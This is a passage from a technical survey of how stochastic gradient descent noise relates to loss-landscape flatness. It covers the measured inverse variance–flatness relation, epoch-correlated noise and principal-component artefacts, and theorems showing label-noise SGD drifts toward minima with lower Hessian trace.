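Feng and Tu (preprint 2020, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021) measured weight fluctuations directly. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, trained to classify the MNIST digits with cross-entropy loss, a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1. Once the loss was low and falling only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the two hidden layers for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

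They applied principal component analysis to this record, which finds the direction in which the weights varied most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, the covariance matrix of the weight fluctuations. Even without the first component, more than 90% of the variance was in the first 35 directions, so the weights moved mostly within a small part of weight space.

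The weights drifted steadily along the first component and moved roughly like a random walk in all the other directions. Moving along the first component mostly widens the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its outputs for the wrong ones, which keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss. Feng and Tu left this component out of the comparison with flatness.

For every other component they moved the weights away from the solution in both directions until the loss had risen to e ≈ 2.72 times its starting value. The distance between these two points is the flatness F. The logarithm of the loss followed a parabola closely near the solution:

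$$\ln L(\theta) \approx \ln L_0 + \frac{4\theta^2}{F^2}$$

where L₀ is the loss at the solution. Differentiating twice gives a curvature of 8L₀/F² at θ = 0. L₀ is the same for every direction, so F is proportional to 1/√λ.

The weight variance fell roughly in proportion to F⁻⁴ as F rose, across different batch sizes and learning rates. It was therefore roughly proportional to the square of the curvature, λ². A direction with a tenth of the curvature of another had about a hundredth of its variance, whereas inverse-curvature scaling would give it ten times the other's variance.

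Inverse-curvature scaling is an instance of the fluctuation–response relation in physics, in which quantities that move most when pushed also fluctuate most. In *Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a conference talk about this work, Tu calls the finding an inverse Einstein relation and suggests that SGD acts like a system whose effective temperature depends on the shape of the loss.

To explain the result, Feng and Tu treated each minibatch as a spring that pulls the weights toward the minimum of its own loss surface. The pull equals the spring's stiffness times the distance to that minimum. In flatter directions the springs are softer, with a stiffness roughly proportional to F⁻², but the minibatches' minima are further apart, by a distance roughly proportional to F. The variance of the pull scales as the square of the product, so it is roughly proportional to F⁻².

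This gives a weight variance proportional to F⁻², or to λ, instead of the F⁻⁴ they measured. They suggest that the gap comes from nonlinear effects and from simplifications in their theory, which treats the springs' stiffnesses and positions as uncorrelated.

The gap looks larger under the stationary formula, which gives a weight variance proportional to λ² only if the noise variance is proportional to λ³. An exponent of 3 is far above the measured values and above the limit of 2 that Zhang, Yang and Tu derived. Feng and Tu's theory predicts a weight variance proportional to λ only because it doesn't use the stationary formula. They assume that the weights have moved so little that the average loss has not yet pulled them back, so the kicks from the noise add up and the weight variance is proportional to the noise variance.

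### Replacing the loss with another energy

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* that the result looks strange only because Feng and Tu treated the loss as the system's energy. A physical system at constant temperature follows the Boltzmann distribution, in which lower-energy states are more probable. Near a solution, a network's weights also follow a distribution of this kind, but its energy function is different from the loss.

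This energy is proportional to ½θᵀΣ⁻¹θ, where θ is now the vector of displacements from the solution. Its curvature is lowest in the directions where the weights vary most, which is the usual relation between flatness and fluctuation.

The argument removes the apparent conflict with statistical physics but explains little else, because the new energy is derived from the weight fluctuations. Any bell-shaped distribution of weights has an energy function that is flattest in the directions where the weights vary most, whatever the training algorithm. Why the weights vary less in directions where the loss is flat is still an open question.

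Xiong and colleagues also tried to check the power law. Instead of measuring the curvature of the loss, they worked it out from the noise and the weight fluctuations, using the matrix version of the stationary formula:

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H \approx \eta\, C$$

They trained a network with two hidden layers and ranked the principal components by variance. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight variance fell with the rank i as i^−2.5, the noise fell as i^−1.3, and the curvature they inferred rose as i^1.2. They did not find Feng and Tu's inverse relation, and suggest that the definition of F may be responsible, because F measures the loss rather far from the minimum.

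Combining these exponents gives a weight variance proportional to about λ^−2.1, so the weights would vary more in flat directions. It also gives noise proportional to about λ^−1.1, which would be weakest where the loss is sharpest. Direct measurements show that noise instead increases with curvature, so the inferred curvatures are probably wrong. The equation holds only once the fluctuations are stationary. If the weights haven't had time to spread out fully in some directions, their variance there is too small, and the equation overestimates the curvature.

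### Kicks that cancel over an epoch

The stationary formula assumes that the gradient noise is independent from one step to the next. Most training code violates this assumption because it shuffles the data and uses every example once before repeating any. In *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Kühn and Rosenow (2023) worked out how this affects the weight fluctuations.

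If the weights hardly change during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise adds up to zero. Suppose an epoch has only two batches. If the first gives a gradient that is 3 too large, the second must give one that is 3 too small. With M batches in an epoch, the correlation between the noise in any two of them is −1/(M − 1), which is about −0.001 for 1,000 batches.

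This correlation is small, but it applies to every pair of batches in the epoch, and how much it matters depends on how long the effect of a kick lasts. With η = 0.01 and λ = 10, the effect shrinks by a tenth at each step, so almost nothing is left after 50 steps, long before the rest of the epoch could cancel it. With λ = 0.01, about 90% of the effect remains after 1,000 steps, so the later kicks do cancel it.

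In a very flat direction, then, the weights make a random walk that comes back to its starting point at the end of each epoch. After k of the M steps, the variance of such a walk is about η²c·k(M − k)/M. Averaging this over the epoch gives

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{\eta^2 c\,M}{6}$$

The curvature no longer appears in the formula, except through c. Independent kicks would give ηc/(2λ), and the two expressions are equal at a crossover curvature of 3/(ηM). Kühn and Rosenow also include momentum, a common addition to SGD in which each step contains a fraction β of the previous one. The crossover is then

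$$\lambda_{\text{cross}} = \frac{3(1-\beta)}{\eta M}$$

If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature λ, the weight variance is constant above the crossover and proportional to λ below it. For plain SGD with η = 0.01 and 1,000 batches per epoch, the crossover is at λ = 0.3. A direction whose curvature and noise variance are both 0.01 has a weight variance of about 0.00017, compared with 0.0050 if the noise were independent from step to step.

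Kühn and Rosenow tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and a momentum of 0.9 until it classified every training example correctly, then continued for another 20 epochs (20,000 steps) at a fixed learning rate of 0.0007. They computed the 5,000 sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian H, subtracted the steady drift of the weights and measured how much the weights varied along each eigenvector during those 20 epochs.

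The crossover was at a curvature λ of about 0.43, and only 35 of the 5,000 directions were sharper than that. The weight variance was roughly constant above the crossover, as the theory predicts, and proportional to λ^1.08 below it. The variance of the individual steps was proportional to λ^1.07, so in the flat directions the weight fluctuations depended on curvature in nearly the same way as the noise. The pattern held at different learning rates, momentum values and batch sizes. It also appeared in ResNet-20, a deeper network, although the exponent there was 0.82, with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

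The best evidence for their explanation comes from a run in which they drew each minibatch from the whole dataset, so that examples could repeat within an epoch. This removed the correlations in gradient noise between steps. The variance of the individual steps stayed the same, but the weight variance was now constant over a much wider range of curvatures. It fell only in the flattest directions, which they attribute to the limited length of the recording.

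This also explains an apparent disagreement with earlier work. Kühn and Rosenow note that Kunin and colleagues predicted weight fluctuations of equal size in every direction and confirmed this in experiments, but that those experiments did not cover the flat directions.

The derivation assumes that C and H have the same eigenvectors, which is only approximately true in real networks. In a simulation where the cosine similarity between the two matrices was 0.96, the predictions were accurate except at very small curvatures. When C and H were unrelated, the predicted relation between weight variance and curvature did not hold.

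Smaller fluctuations in flat directions also lower the average training loss. Fluctuations along one direction raise it by ½λ times the weight variance, where λ is the curvature in that direction. Each flat direction adds little, but there are thousands of them. Over the 5,000 directions in LeNet, the predicted increase in loss was 62% lower than if the weights varied equally in all of them.

### How principal components exaggerate the relation

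The theory of cancelling kicks predicts a weight variance proportional to λ in flat directions, as does Feng and Tu's own theory, but Feng and Tu measured a variance proportional to λ². Kühn and Rosenow think part of this difference comes from principal component analysis.

They simulated SGD for 12,000 steps in 2,500 dimensions, with the same curvature and noise in every direction. The numbers of steps and dimensions match those for the layer Feng and Tu studied over ten epochs. In the original coordinates, the variance was the same everywhere, as it should be. In the principal components, it differed strongly between directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most and the least variance, so when the number of steps is not much larger than the number of dimensions, chance differences in variance look like structure.

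The eigenvectors of H don't have this problem, because they come from the loss at one setting of the weights rather than an average over steps. Kühn and Rosenow analysed the 450 weights in the first convolutional layer of LeNet both ways, over ten epochs. Every curvature in this layer was below the crossover, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.

| Network and weights | Directions | Exponent p, where variance ∝ λ^p |
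|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tu: one layer of a fully connected network | Principal components | About 2 |
| Kühn and Rosenow: first layer of LeNet | Principal components | 1.54 |
| Kühn and Rosenow: first layer of LeNet | Eigenvectors of H | 1.02 |
| Kühn and Rosenow: all of LeNet, below the crossover | Eigenvectors of H | 1.08 |
| Kühn and Rosenow: all of ResNet-20 | Eigenvectors of H | 0.82 |

In the one layer analysed both ways, changing the directions raised the exponent by 0.5. The same change in Feng and Tu's network would close about half the gap between their theory and their measurement. Noise that grows a little faster than the curvature, as it does with cross-entropy, could close more of it. But the size of the artefact depends on the number of weights and the length of the recording, so one can't just subtract 0.5 from their result.

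The weights still vary less in flatter directions when measured along the eigenvectors of H, so the artefact changes only the size of the effect. An exponent of about 1 is the better estimate, because these eigenvectors don't depend on the fluctuations being measured.

### Coupling between layers

*Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* compares linear networks with one and two layers, trained on random inputs with noisy labels, to find the simplest network in which the inverse relation appears. Its theory assumes that gradient noise is independent from step to step and that the weight fluctuations are stationary, so neither noise cancellation over an epoch nor a short recording affects its results.

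In a one-layer network, the weights vary equally in all directions when there are roughly 100 times as many examples as inputs. With fewer examples, they vary more in some directions than in others. But when the researchers moved the weights along the directions of high and low variance, the loss rose by about the same amount in each, so the size of the fluctuations had no systematic relation to flatness.

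The inverse relation does appear with two layers, because the weights of one layer determine how strongly the loss depends on the weights of the other. Take a network with a single weight in each layer, whose output is w₂w₁x, and suppose the inputs have an average square of 1. If training has reached w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2\\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3\\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

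The loss is nine times as sharp along w₁ as along w₂. The gradient for an example with error r is rx times (w₂, w₁) = (3, 1), so each update moves w₁ three times as far as w₂. The variance of w₁ is therefore nine times that of w₂, matching the ratio of the curvatures. Layer by layer, the weights vary less where the loss is flatter.

The two weights behave differently when taken together. The eigenvectors of H are (3, 1), with curvature 10, and (1, −3), with curvature 0. A small step along (1, −3) doesn't change the product w₂w₁, so the loss is flat in that direction and the examples produce no noise along it. Larger two-layer networks have many such directions without curvature or noise, and the paper identifies them as a crucial part of the result.

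Feng and Tu measured the weights of one layer at a time, so coupling between layers could have contributed to their result, though it's hard to tell how much. The theory assumes linear layers, large samples and batches, and small learning rates, and its simplest formulas also assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The theory also can't explain the results for LeNet as a whole, where Kühn and Rosenow used the eigenvectors of the full Hessian.

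### Directions that never settle

After noise displaces the weights along a direction with curvature λ, they take about 1/(ηλ) steps to return, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, this is 10 steps when λ is 10, 1,000 steps when λ is 0.1, and 100 million steps when λ is one millionth. A network has very many directions nearly this flat, so in practice the fluctuations along them never become stationary.

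Ignashin and colleagues built their analysis around this point. They start many runs from the same weights and calculate how far apart the runs are after n steps. If the curvature is the same for every minibatch, their formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}_n = \frac{\eta c}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^{2n}\right]$$

In sharp directions, the bracket soon reaches 1, which leaves the stationary formula. If c is γλ, with γ a constant, the variance levels off at about ηγ/2 whatever the curvature. In very flat directions the bracket is about 2ηλn, so the λ in it cancels the λ in the denominator:

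$$\mathrm{Var}_n \approx \eta^2 c\,n$$

This is the variance of n independent kicks with nothing pulling the weights back. It keeps growing with n and is proportional to c. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, so is the weight variance at any given step. Ignashin and colleagues conclude that the inverse relation results from fluctuations that haven't become stationary.

The next table applies their formula after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

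| Curvature λ | Weight variance with c = 1 | Weight variance with c = λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00053 | 0.0053 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.0043 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.000099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.000010 |

With c = λ, the variance is nearly constant across the sharp directions, then falls in proportion to the curvature toward the flat ones. So a short recording is enough to produce an inverse relation, without cancelling kicks, coupled layers or principal components. But this requires noise that follows the curvature. With isotropic noise, the variance rises toward the flat directions and then levels off. The inverse relation therefore remains evidence against constant isotropic noise, even if we can infer little from it about how the weights would be distributed after an endless run.

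Feng and Tu followed a single run over time. For such a run, the variance of a free random walk around its own mean averages about η²cT/6 over T steps, which is also proportional to c.

Ignashin and colleagues tested the formula on a network trained on MNIST with 386 weights, few enough to compute the full Hessian. They started 1,000 runs from the same solution. The spread between runs soon stopped growing in the sharp directions but kept growing in those with curvature near zero. They found the same pattern in a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text with each letter shifted by one place in the alphabet. The spread in each flat direction was small, but there were so many of these directions that the runs moved noticeably apart.

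They also trained a language model with 6.6 million weights and followed 50 runs along its 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at nearly the same value in all 20 directions, and that value rose with the learning rate. This is only weak evidence that the variance doesn't depend on curvature, because the curvatures were all between 46.5 and 55.8. If the variance were inversely proportional to curvature, it would still have differed by only about 20% across these directions. They didn't test the model's flat directions.

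A short recording could explain several of the results above. It fits Feng and Tu's theory, in which kicks add up before the loss pulls the weights back, and it could explain part of their measurement. With their learning rate of 0.1 and about 12,000 steps, the recording's length would matter for curvatures below roughly 0.003. If they used each example once per epoch, the cancelling kicks would matter for all curvatures below 0.025. A short recording also explains why the variance still fell in the very flattest directions when Kühn and Rosenow let examples repeat.

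The length of the recording can't explain the study's main result. Both recordings lasted 20 epochs, but over much of the range of curvatures, the variance was smaller in flatter directions only when each example appeared once per epoch. In ordinary training, then, the cancellation of gradient noise over each epoch seems to be the more important cause, while the length of the recording matters in even flatter directions.

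An inverse relation can also appear without cancelling kicks or minibatches. In *Dropout in training neural networks*, Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021) trained networks on all their data at every step, so the randomness came not from minibatches but from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. They tested fully connected networks on MNIST, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a translation dataset. In all of them, the variance was larger in sharper directions.

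They sampled the weights over 3,000 steps. Dropout makes a new random selection at each step, so the noise it adds doesn't cancel over an epoch, but a short recording could still have produced the relation for the weights. They also found the relation for the gradients, which they sampled with training stopped so that the weights couldn't move. This result concerns the dropout noise itself, so the length of the recording doesn't affect it.

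## How can noise move training along a valley toward flatter solutions?

On the floor of a valley of minima the gradient is zero, so without noise the weights stay wherever they first arrive. Gradient noise keeps them slightly off the floor. At a given distance from the floor, the loss is higher where the walls are steeper, so the downhill direction points partly along the valley, toward its flatter part. Over many steps, these small movements along the valley add up to a steady drift.

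### A force from the fluctuations

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, use the simplest loss with this shape:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,\lambda(x)\,y^2$$

Here y is a sharp direction and x runs along the floor. Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and λ(x) is the curvature across the valley at position x. Gradient descent follows the negative gradient, whose two components are

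$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}=-\lambda(x)\,y,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=-\tfrac12\,\lambda'(x)\,y^2$$

The component in y changes sign with y. It pulls the weights back to the floor from either side and averages to zero. The component in x contains y², so a displacement to either side pushes the weights the same way along the valley. Averaged over the fluctuations in y, the force along the valley is

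$$-\tfrac12\,\lambda'(x)\,\langle y^2\rangle$$

λ'(x) is the rate at which the curvature rises along the valley, so the minus sign means the force always points toward lower curvature.

Suppose that λ(x) = 1 + x², the learning rate is 0.01, and the noise variance in y is 0.1 times the curvature. The variance ⟨y²⟩ is then about 0.0005, so the weights are typically about 0.02 away from the valley floor. At x = 1, where the curvature is 2, the force along the valley is −0.0005, and each step lowers x by 0.000005 on average. The noise in a single step typically moves y about 900 times as far, but it pushes in both directions and the loss pulls the weights back towards the floor. Nothing opposes the movement in x, so after 200,000 steps x has fallen to 0.37 and the curvature to about 1.14.

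With a learning rate of 0.1, the same drift takes 2,000 steps. The number of steps is proportional to 1/η² because the learning rate η sets both the length of each step and the size of the fluctuations.

The force requires y² to stay above zero, but the movement in y needn't be random. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) gives a rule for computing the step size from the current loss and gradient. Near the minima, this step size is about 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H, at which gradient descent overshoots the floor and lands equally far up the other side. The resulting drift lowers the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue without any gradient noise.

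### Log-determinant or trace

The stationary variance ηc/(2λ), where c is the variance of the noise in y, determines how the force depends on curvature. The table applies this formula to three kinds of noise, with c₀ and s as constants.

| Noise variance c | Weight variance ⟨y²⟩ | Force along the valley | Quantity the force lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ (constant) | ηc₀/(2λ) | −(ηc₀/4) · λ′/λ | ln λ |
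| sλ | ηs/2 | −(ηs/4) · λ′ | λ |
| sλ² | ηsλ/2 | −(ηs/4) · λλ′ | λ² |

Both readings of the hypothesis therefore predict a drift toward flatter solutions, but constant noise effectively penalises ln λ, while curvature-proportional noise penalises λ itself. Zhang, Yang and Tu measured exponents between 1 and about 1.5 for cross-entropy, so its penalty should grow somewhat faster than λ.

With several sharp directions, the forces add up. The sum of the ln λ is the log-determinant of H, leaving out the level directions, and the sum of the λ is the trace of H. These can rank solutions differently. A solution with curvatures of 100 and 1 has a determinant of 100 and a trace of 101, while one with curvatures of 20 and 10 has a determinant of 200 and a trace of 30. Constant noise favours the first solution because its determinant is smaller, and curvature-proportional noise favours the second because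 its trace is smaller. Halving any curvature lowers the log-determinant by the same amount, but halving a curvature of 100 lowers the trace a hundred times as much as halving a curvature of 1.

The two kinds of noise also affect the average training loss differently. Fluctuations raise it by ½λ⟨y²⟩. Under constant noise this increase is ηc₀/4 at any curvature, so in a flatter place the weights fluctuate more widely but the average loss is the same. With curvature-proportional noise the increase is ηsλ/4, so the average loss falls as the solution gets flatter. When the gradient covariance C equals the Hessian H, Jastrzębski and colleagues derive an average loss of η/(4B) times the trace of H, where B is the batch size. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) reports numerical evidence that the relations Jastrzębski and colleagues derive may not hold beyond this special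 case. Its experiments support a more general relation among learning rate, batch size, gradient covariance and Hessian.

In ordinary training, the kicks cancel over an epoch, which reduces the fluctuations in fairly flat directions. The force from those directions should then be weaker too, giving the sharpest directions an even larger share of the influence on where the weights drift.

### Noise along the valley

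So far the noise has acted only across the valley. Noise along it makes the weights wander, and the wandering can undo part of the drift. Yang, Tang and Tu give the noise a constant strength Δ across the valley and a strength Δ/κ along it, so κ is the ratio of the two. They define Δ so that ⟨y²⟩ = Δ/λ. The average force along the valley is then

$$-\tfrac12\,\lambda'(x)\,\frac{\Delta}{\lambda(x)}=-\frac{d}{dx}\left[\frac{\Delta}{2}\ln\lambda(x)\right]$$

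The weights behave like a particle on a slope of height (Δ/2) ln λ, with random kicks of strength Δ/κ. After a long time, the probability of finding such a particle at x is proportional to the exponential of minus the height divided by the strength of the kicks:

$$P(x)\propto \exp\left[-\frac{(\Delta/2)\ln\lambda(x)}{\Delta/\kappa}\right]=\lambda(x)^{-\kappa/2}$$

A point where the curvature is 1 is favoured over one where it is 4 by a factor of 4^(κ/2), or 2^κ. The odds are 2 to 1 when the noise is equally strong along and across the valley (κ = 1), and 1,024 to 1 when it is ten times stronger across the valley than along it (κ = 10).

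Yang, Tang and Tu express this as an extra term in the loss. They define the flatness as F = 1/√λ and show that the weights are distributed as if training took place at constant noise strength Δ on the effective loss

$$L_{\text{eff}}(x,y)=\tfrac12\,\lambda(x)\,y^2+\Delta(1-\kappa)\ln F(x)$$

For κ above 1, the second term is lower where the valley is flatter. In the example with κ = 10, this term makes the weights 512 times as likely to be at a given point on the flatter part of the floor as at a given point on the sharper part. The flatter part is also twice as wide at any loss, which doubles the ratio to 1,024.

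If κ = 1, the extra term disappears, but the 2 to 1 preference remains because of the greater width. Yang, Tang and Tu attribute the preference for flat solutions to the anisotropy of the noise, but in their model isotropic noise already produces a preference, and anisotropy greatly strengthens it.

The noise strength Δ cancels out of P(x), so in a perfectly level valley more noise speeds up the drift without changing where the weights end up. This version of the model only needs noise that is weaker along the valley floor than across it. Because Δ is the same at every x, the model doesn't use the idea that noise grows with curvature from one solution to the next.

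### A valley with a sloping floor

Real valleys are rarely quite level, and the flattest solution needn't be the one with the lowest loss. Yang, Tang and Tu add a gentle slope in a second model and derive the noise from random minibatches. Each minibatch has the same loss surface as the full training set, shifted by a small random amount. A shift changes the gradient by H times the shift, so the noise covariance is

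$$C=2\sigma H^2$$

where 2σ is the variance of the shifts. A smaller batch means a larger σ. This is noise proportional to the square of the curvature, the steepest of the three cases above.

In their main simulation, the curvature across the valley is λ(x) = 8 − 2x² + x⁴, and the loss on the floor is 0.004x². The floor is lowest at x = 0, where the curvature is 8, and the valley is flattest at x = ±1, where the curvature is 7. Close to x = 0, the slope of the floor pulls the weights back with a force of −0.008x. The variance in y is ησλ, or about 8ησ, and λ′ is about −4x, so the fluctuations push the weights outward with a force of 16ησx. The two forces balance when ησ = 0.0005.

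This threshold separates the first two of three phases:

- Below it, training settles at the lowest point, although flatter solutions are nearby.
- Above it, training settles at a flatter point with a slightly higher loss. More noise moves this point closer to the flattest one.
- With far too much noise, training diverges.

In simulations with a learning rate of 0.04, the change from the first phase to the second occurred at σ = 0.0105, so ησ = 0.00042, close to the predicted value. Near the threshold, training took very long to settle because the two forces almost cancel. Beyond it, more noise made the search faster.

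Training diverges when the learning rate η times the average curvature exceeds 2, the usual limit for gradient descent. Noise raises the average curvature by spreading the weights along the valley into its steeper parts, so training can withstand more noise in flatter valleys. The limit also contains an extra factor of η, so at the same ησ, a run with a large learning rate diverges sooner than one with a small batch.

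Yang, Tang and Tu also computed the distribution over the whole plane numerically. The weights kept circulating around the final solution in a preferred direction, which can't happen in a physical system in equilibrium at constant temperature. The model therefore behaves differently from a warm particle, although both favour flatness.

The model has only two weights, and its noise doesn't vanish on the valley floor, unlike minibatch noise when a network fits every example. So it can't show how strong the effect is in a trained network. Some of the same researchers studied networks as well as a model in a follow-up, *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They found that SGD first moves between valleys toward flatter regions and then gets confined to one valley. Stronger noise delays this confinement,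 which makes a flat final solution more likely.

A similar competition may slow down training. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a valley with a sloping floor to model how language models train. If the valley narrows as its floor descends, the force from the fluctuations points uphill and can keep the weights from moving down it, even though the gradient along the floor pushes them downhill. The paper calls this effect entropic trapping.

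### Basins at constant temperature

The constant-temperature account reaches the log-determinant by another route. At temperature T, the probability of any set of weights w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). To get the probability of a whole basin, one adds this up over all the points in it. Near a minimum with loss L₀ and curvatures λᵢ, the sum gives

$$P(\text{basin})\propto e^{-L_0/T}\prod_i\sqrt{\frac{2\pi T}{\lambda_i}}\;\propto\;\frac{e^{-L_0/T}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

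The exponential gives more weight to deeper basins, and the square root to wider ones. For one sharp direction, the width factor is λ^(−1/2), the same as the valley result for κ = 1. A basin twice as wide as another in one direction has less weight overall if its loss is higher by more than about 0.69T, so width can outweigh larger differences in loss at higher temperatures.

Smith and Le connect this formula to a reason for expecting good predictions. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all the weights that were plausible beforehand. Near a minimum, the negative logarithm of the evidence is approximately

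$$C_0+\tfrac12\sum_i\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{r}$$

where C₀ is the summed loss, including a penalty on large weights, and r is the strength of that penalty. The second term is high when only a small fraction of the plausible weights fits the data. Smith and Le show that isotropic noise at a temperature of 1, measured on the summed loss, would make training end in each basin with a probability proportional to its evidence.

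To extend this to minibatch noise, which isn't isotropic, Smith and Le rely on the finding of Keskar and colleagues that small batches lead to flatter minima. In the curvature-proportional case above, the weights still drift toward flatter solutions, but the drift reduces the trace, which is not the quantity in the formula for the evidence.

The free energy U − TS of Sadrtdinov and colleagues fits this account. In the level valley with isotropic noise, the average loss U is the same everywhere and the entropy S is higher where the valley is wider, so minimising U − TS lowers (T/2) ln λ, as the force does. The temperature they measured in large networks fell to zero at small learning rates because the gradients of all the examples vanish at the solution. The weights then stop fluctuating, and the drift along the valley also stops.

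Reaching equilibrium between separate basins also takes far longer than drifting within a valley. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that the number of steps SGD needs to jump between basins is generally exponential in 1/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, e^(1/η) is about 10⁴³, while 1/η², the timescale for drift within a valley, is 10,000 steps. At small learning rates, then, only the drift within a valley can act in a realistic time.

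### Theorems for noisy labels

The most rigorous results concern a kind of noise that researchers add on purpose. In SGD with label noise, the algorithm adds a fresh random error to each training label every time it uses the example. For squared error, a network that fits all the true labels then has residuals that consist only of this added error. They have the same variance δ² for every example and are unrelated to the inputs. These are the conditions under which the noise covariance matches the Hessian, so for a batch size of 1

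$$C=\delta^2 H$$

holds exactly at every interpolating solution. The force along the valley should therefore lower the trace of H.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) were the first to prove a result of this kind, in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They showed that, under label noise, the weights stay at a solution with zero training error only if no nearby zero-error solution has a smaller average squared gradient of the network's output. For squared error, this average is the trace of H. The result covers networks of any width and depth whose outputs have bounded derivatives up to the third order.

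One of their tests was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero whether or not the labels were noisy. Test error stayed high unless label noise was added, in which case it also fell to zero, but much later, after a time proportional to 1/η², as the theory predicts. In this problem, lowering the trace of H favours matrices of low rank, so the flattest solution is the correct one.

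The proof covers the drift only for about η^(−1.6) steps. In that time the trace falls by an amount proportional to η^0.4, which is negligible at small learning rates. Two papers from 2021 extended the analysis to longer times.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that label noise brings the weights close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty. The strength of the penalty is ηδ²/B, and its form is

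$$R=-\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i\ln\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2}\right)=\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{4}+\frac{\eta\lambda_i^2}{16}+\dots\right)$$

At large learning rates, the stationary variance in a direction with noise sλ is ηs/(2 − ηλ) instead of ηs/2, and substituting this into the force from the valley argument gives the logarithm in R. For small η, only the first term of the logarithm's expansion matters, and R is a quarter of the trace. With η = 0.01, a curvature of 100 adds 35 to R, compared with 25 under the quarter-trace approximation, and a curvature of 190 adds 150, compared with 48. As the largest curvature approaches the stability limit of 2/η, R depends almost entirely on it. As the learning rate rises, the measure of flatness that SGD lowers therefore shifts from the trace toward the largest eigenvalue.

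Damian and colleagues assume smooth outputs, a learning rate safely below the stability limit and a start close to a solution with nearly zero loss. They also assume that the gradient doesn't shrink too quickly as the loss approaches zero. At a stationary point of the penalised loss, small moves along the valley no longer lower the penalty, but a flatter solution may exist elsewhere.

They also tested whether label noise could move a network from a bad solution to a better one. They started a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two solutions with perfect training accuracy. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second had 48%, because they had deliberately made it bad by first training on random labels. They then trained from each solution with a batch size of 256 and a 20% chance of randomly flipping each label. In both cases the trace of H fell and test accuracy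 rose. The network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from the first solution and came within one percentage point of it from the second. Flatness and accuracy changed together, so the test supports the predicted drift but doesn't show that flattening caused the improvement.

Li and colleagues analysed SGD with noise of any shape, letting the learning rate η go to zero and rescaling time so that one unit contains 1/η² steps. In this limit SGD follows a random process that stays on the set of solutions. Noise along the set remains as random motion, and noise across it becomes a drift along the set. Isotropic noise gives random motion plus a drift that lowers the logarithm of the product of the nonzero curvatures. Label noise has no component along the set, so it gives only a smooth flow that lowers the trace. These are the same two penalties as in the simple valley, but this analysis derives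 them for a general loss.

| Result | Noise | Quantity the drift lowers | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanc and colleagues | Label noise | Trace of H | About η^(−1.6) |
| Damian and colleagues | Label noise | R, which approaches ¼ of the trace for small η | At most about η^(−2.5) for a fixed batch size, under a typical form of their gradient condition |
| Li and colleagues | Isotropic | Log-determinant over the sharp directions | Proportional to η^(−2) |
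| Li and colleagues | Label noise | Trace of H | Proportional to η^(−2) |

The theorem of Li and colleagues requires that the solutions form a smooth surface, that H has the same number of nonzero eigenvalues at every solution, and that training starts close enough for gradient descent to reach the surface. A network with many more weights than examples often meets the first two conditions, but the theorem applies in the limit of zero learning rate, which is far from practice.

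Li and colleagues used the theorem to prove that label noise can improve predictions in one model. The model multiplies each of d inputs by a weight of the form u² − v², and only k of the true weights differ from zero. When the inputs are all 1 or −1, the trace of H is proportional to the sum of all the u² and v². The smallest value of u² + v² for a given weight is the weight's absolute value, so minimising the trace also minimises the sum of the absolute weights, a standard way to find solutions with few nonzero weights. SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to k ln d, whereas full-batch gradient descent from a very large starting point needs a number proportional to d. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, k ln d is about 92. The comparison depends on the starting point, because earlier work that Li and colleagues cite shows that gradient descent without noise also favours sparse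 solutions in this model if it starts from small weights.

### From label noise to minibatch noise

These theorems rely on noise that persists at solutions that fit every example. Ordinary minibatch noise is zero there, so the weights stay at such a solution however sharp it is. Damian and colleagues point out that minibatch SGD would never have left the two bad solutions in their experiment. Minibatch noise can still produce a drift before training fits every example, but the drift fades as the loss falls.

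Blanc and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of noise could be related. Training with label noise of fixed size is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with its label too high and once with its label too low. No network can fit both copies, so the noise never dies out. Training on data that are hard to fit for other reasons might have a similar effect, though Blanc and colleagues didn't prove this.

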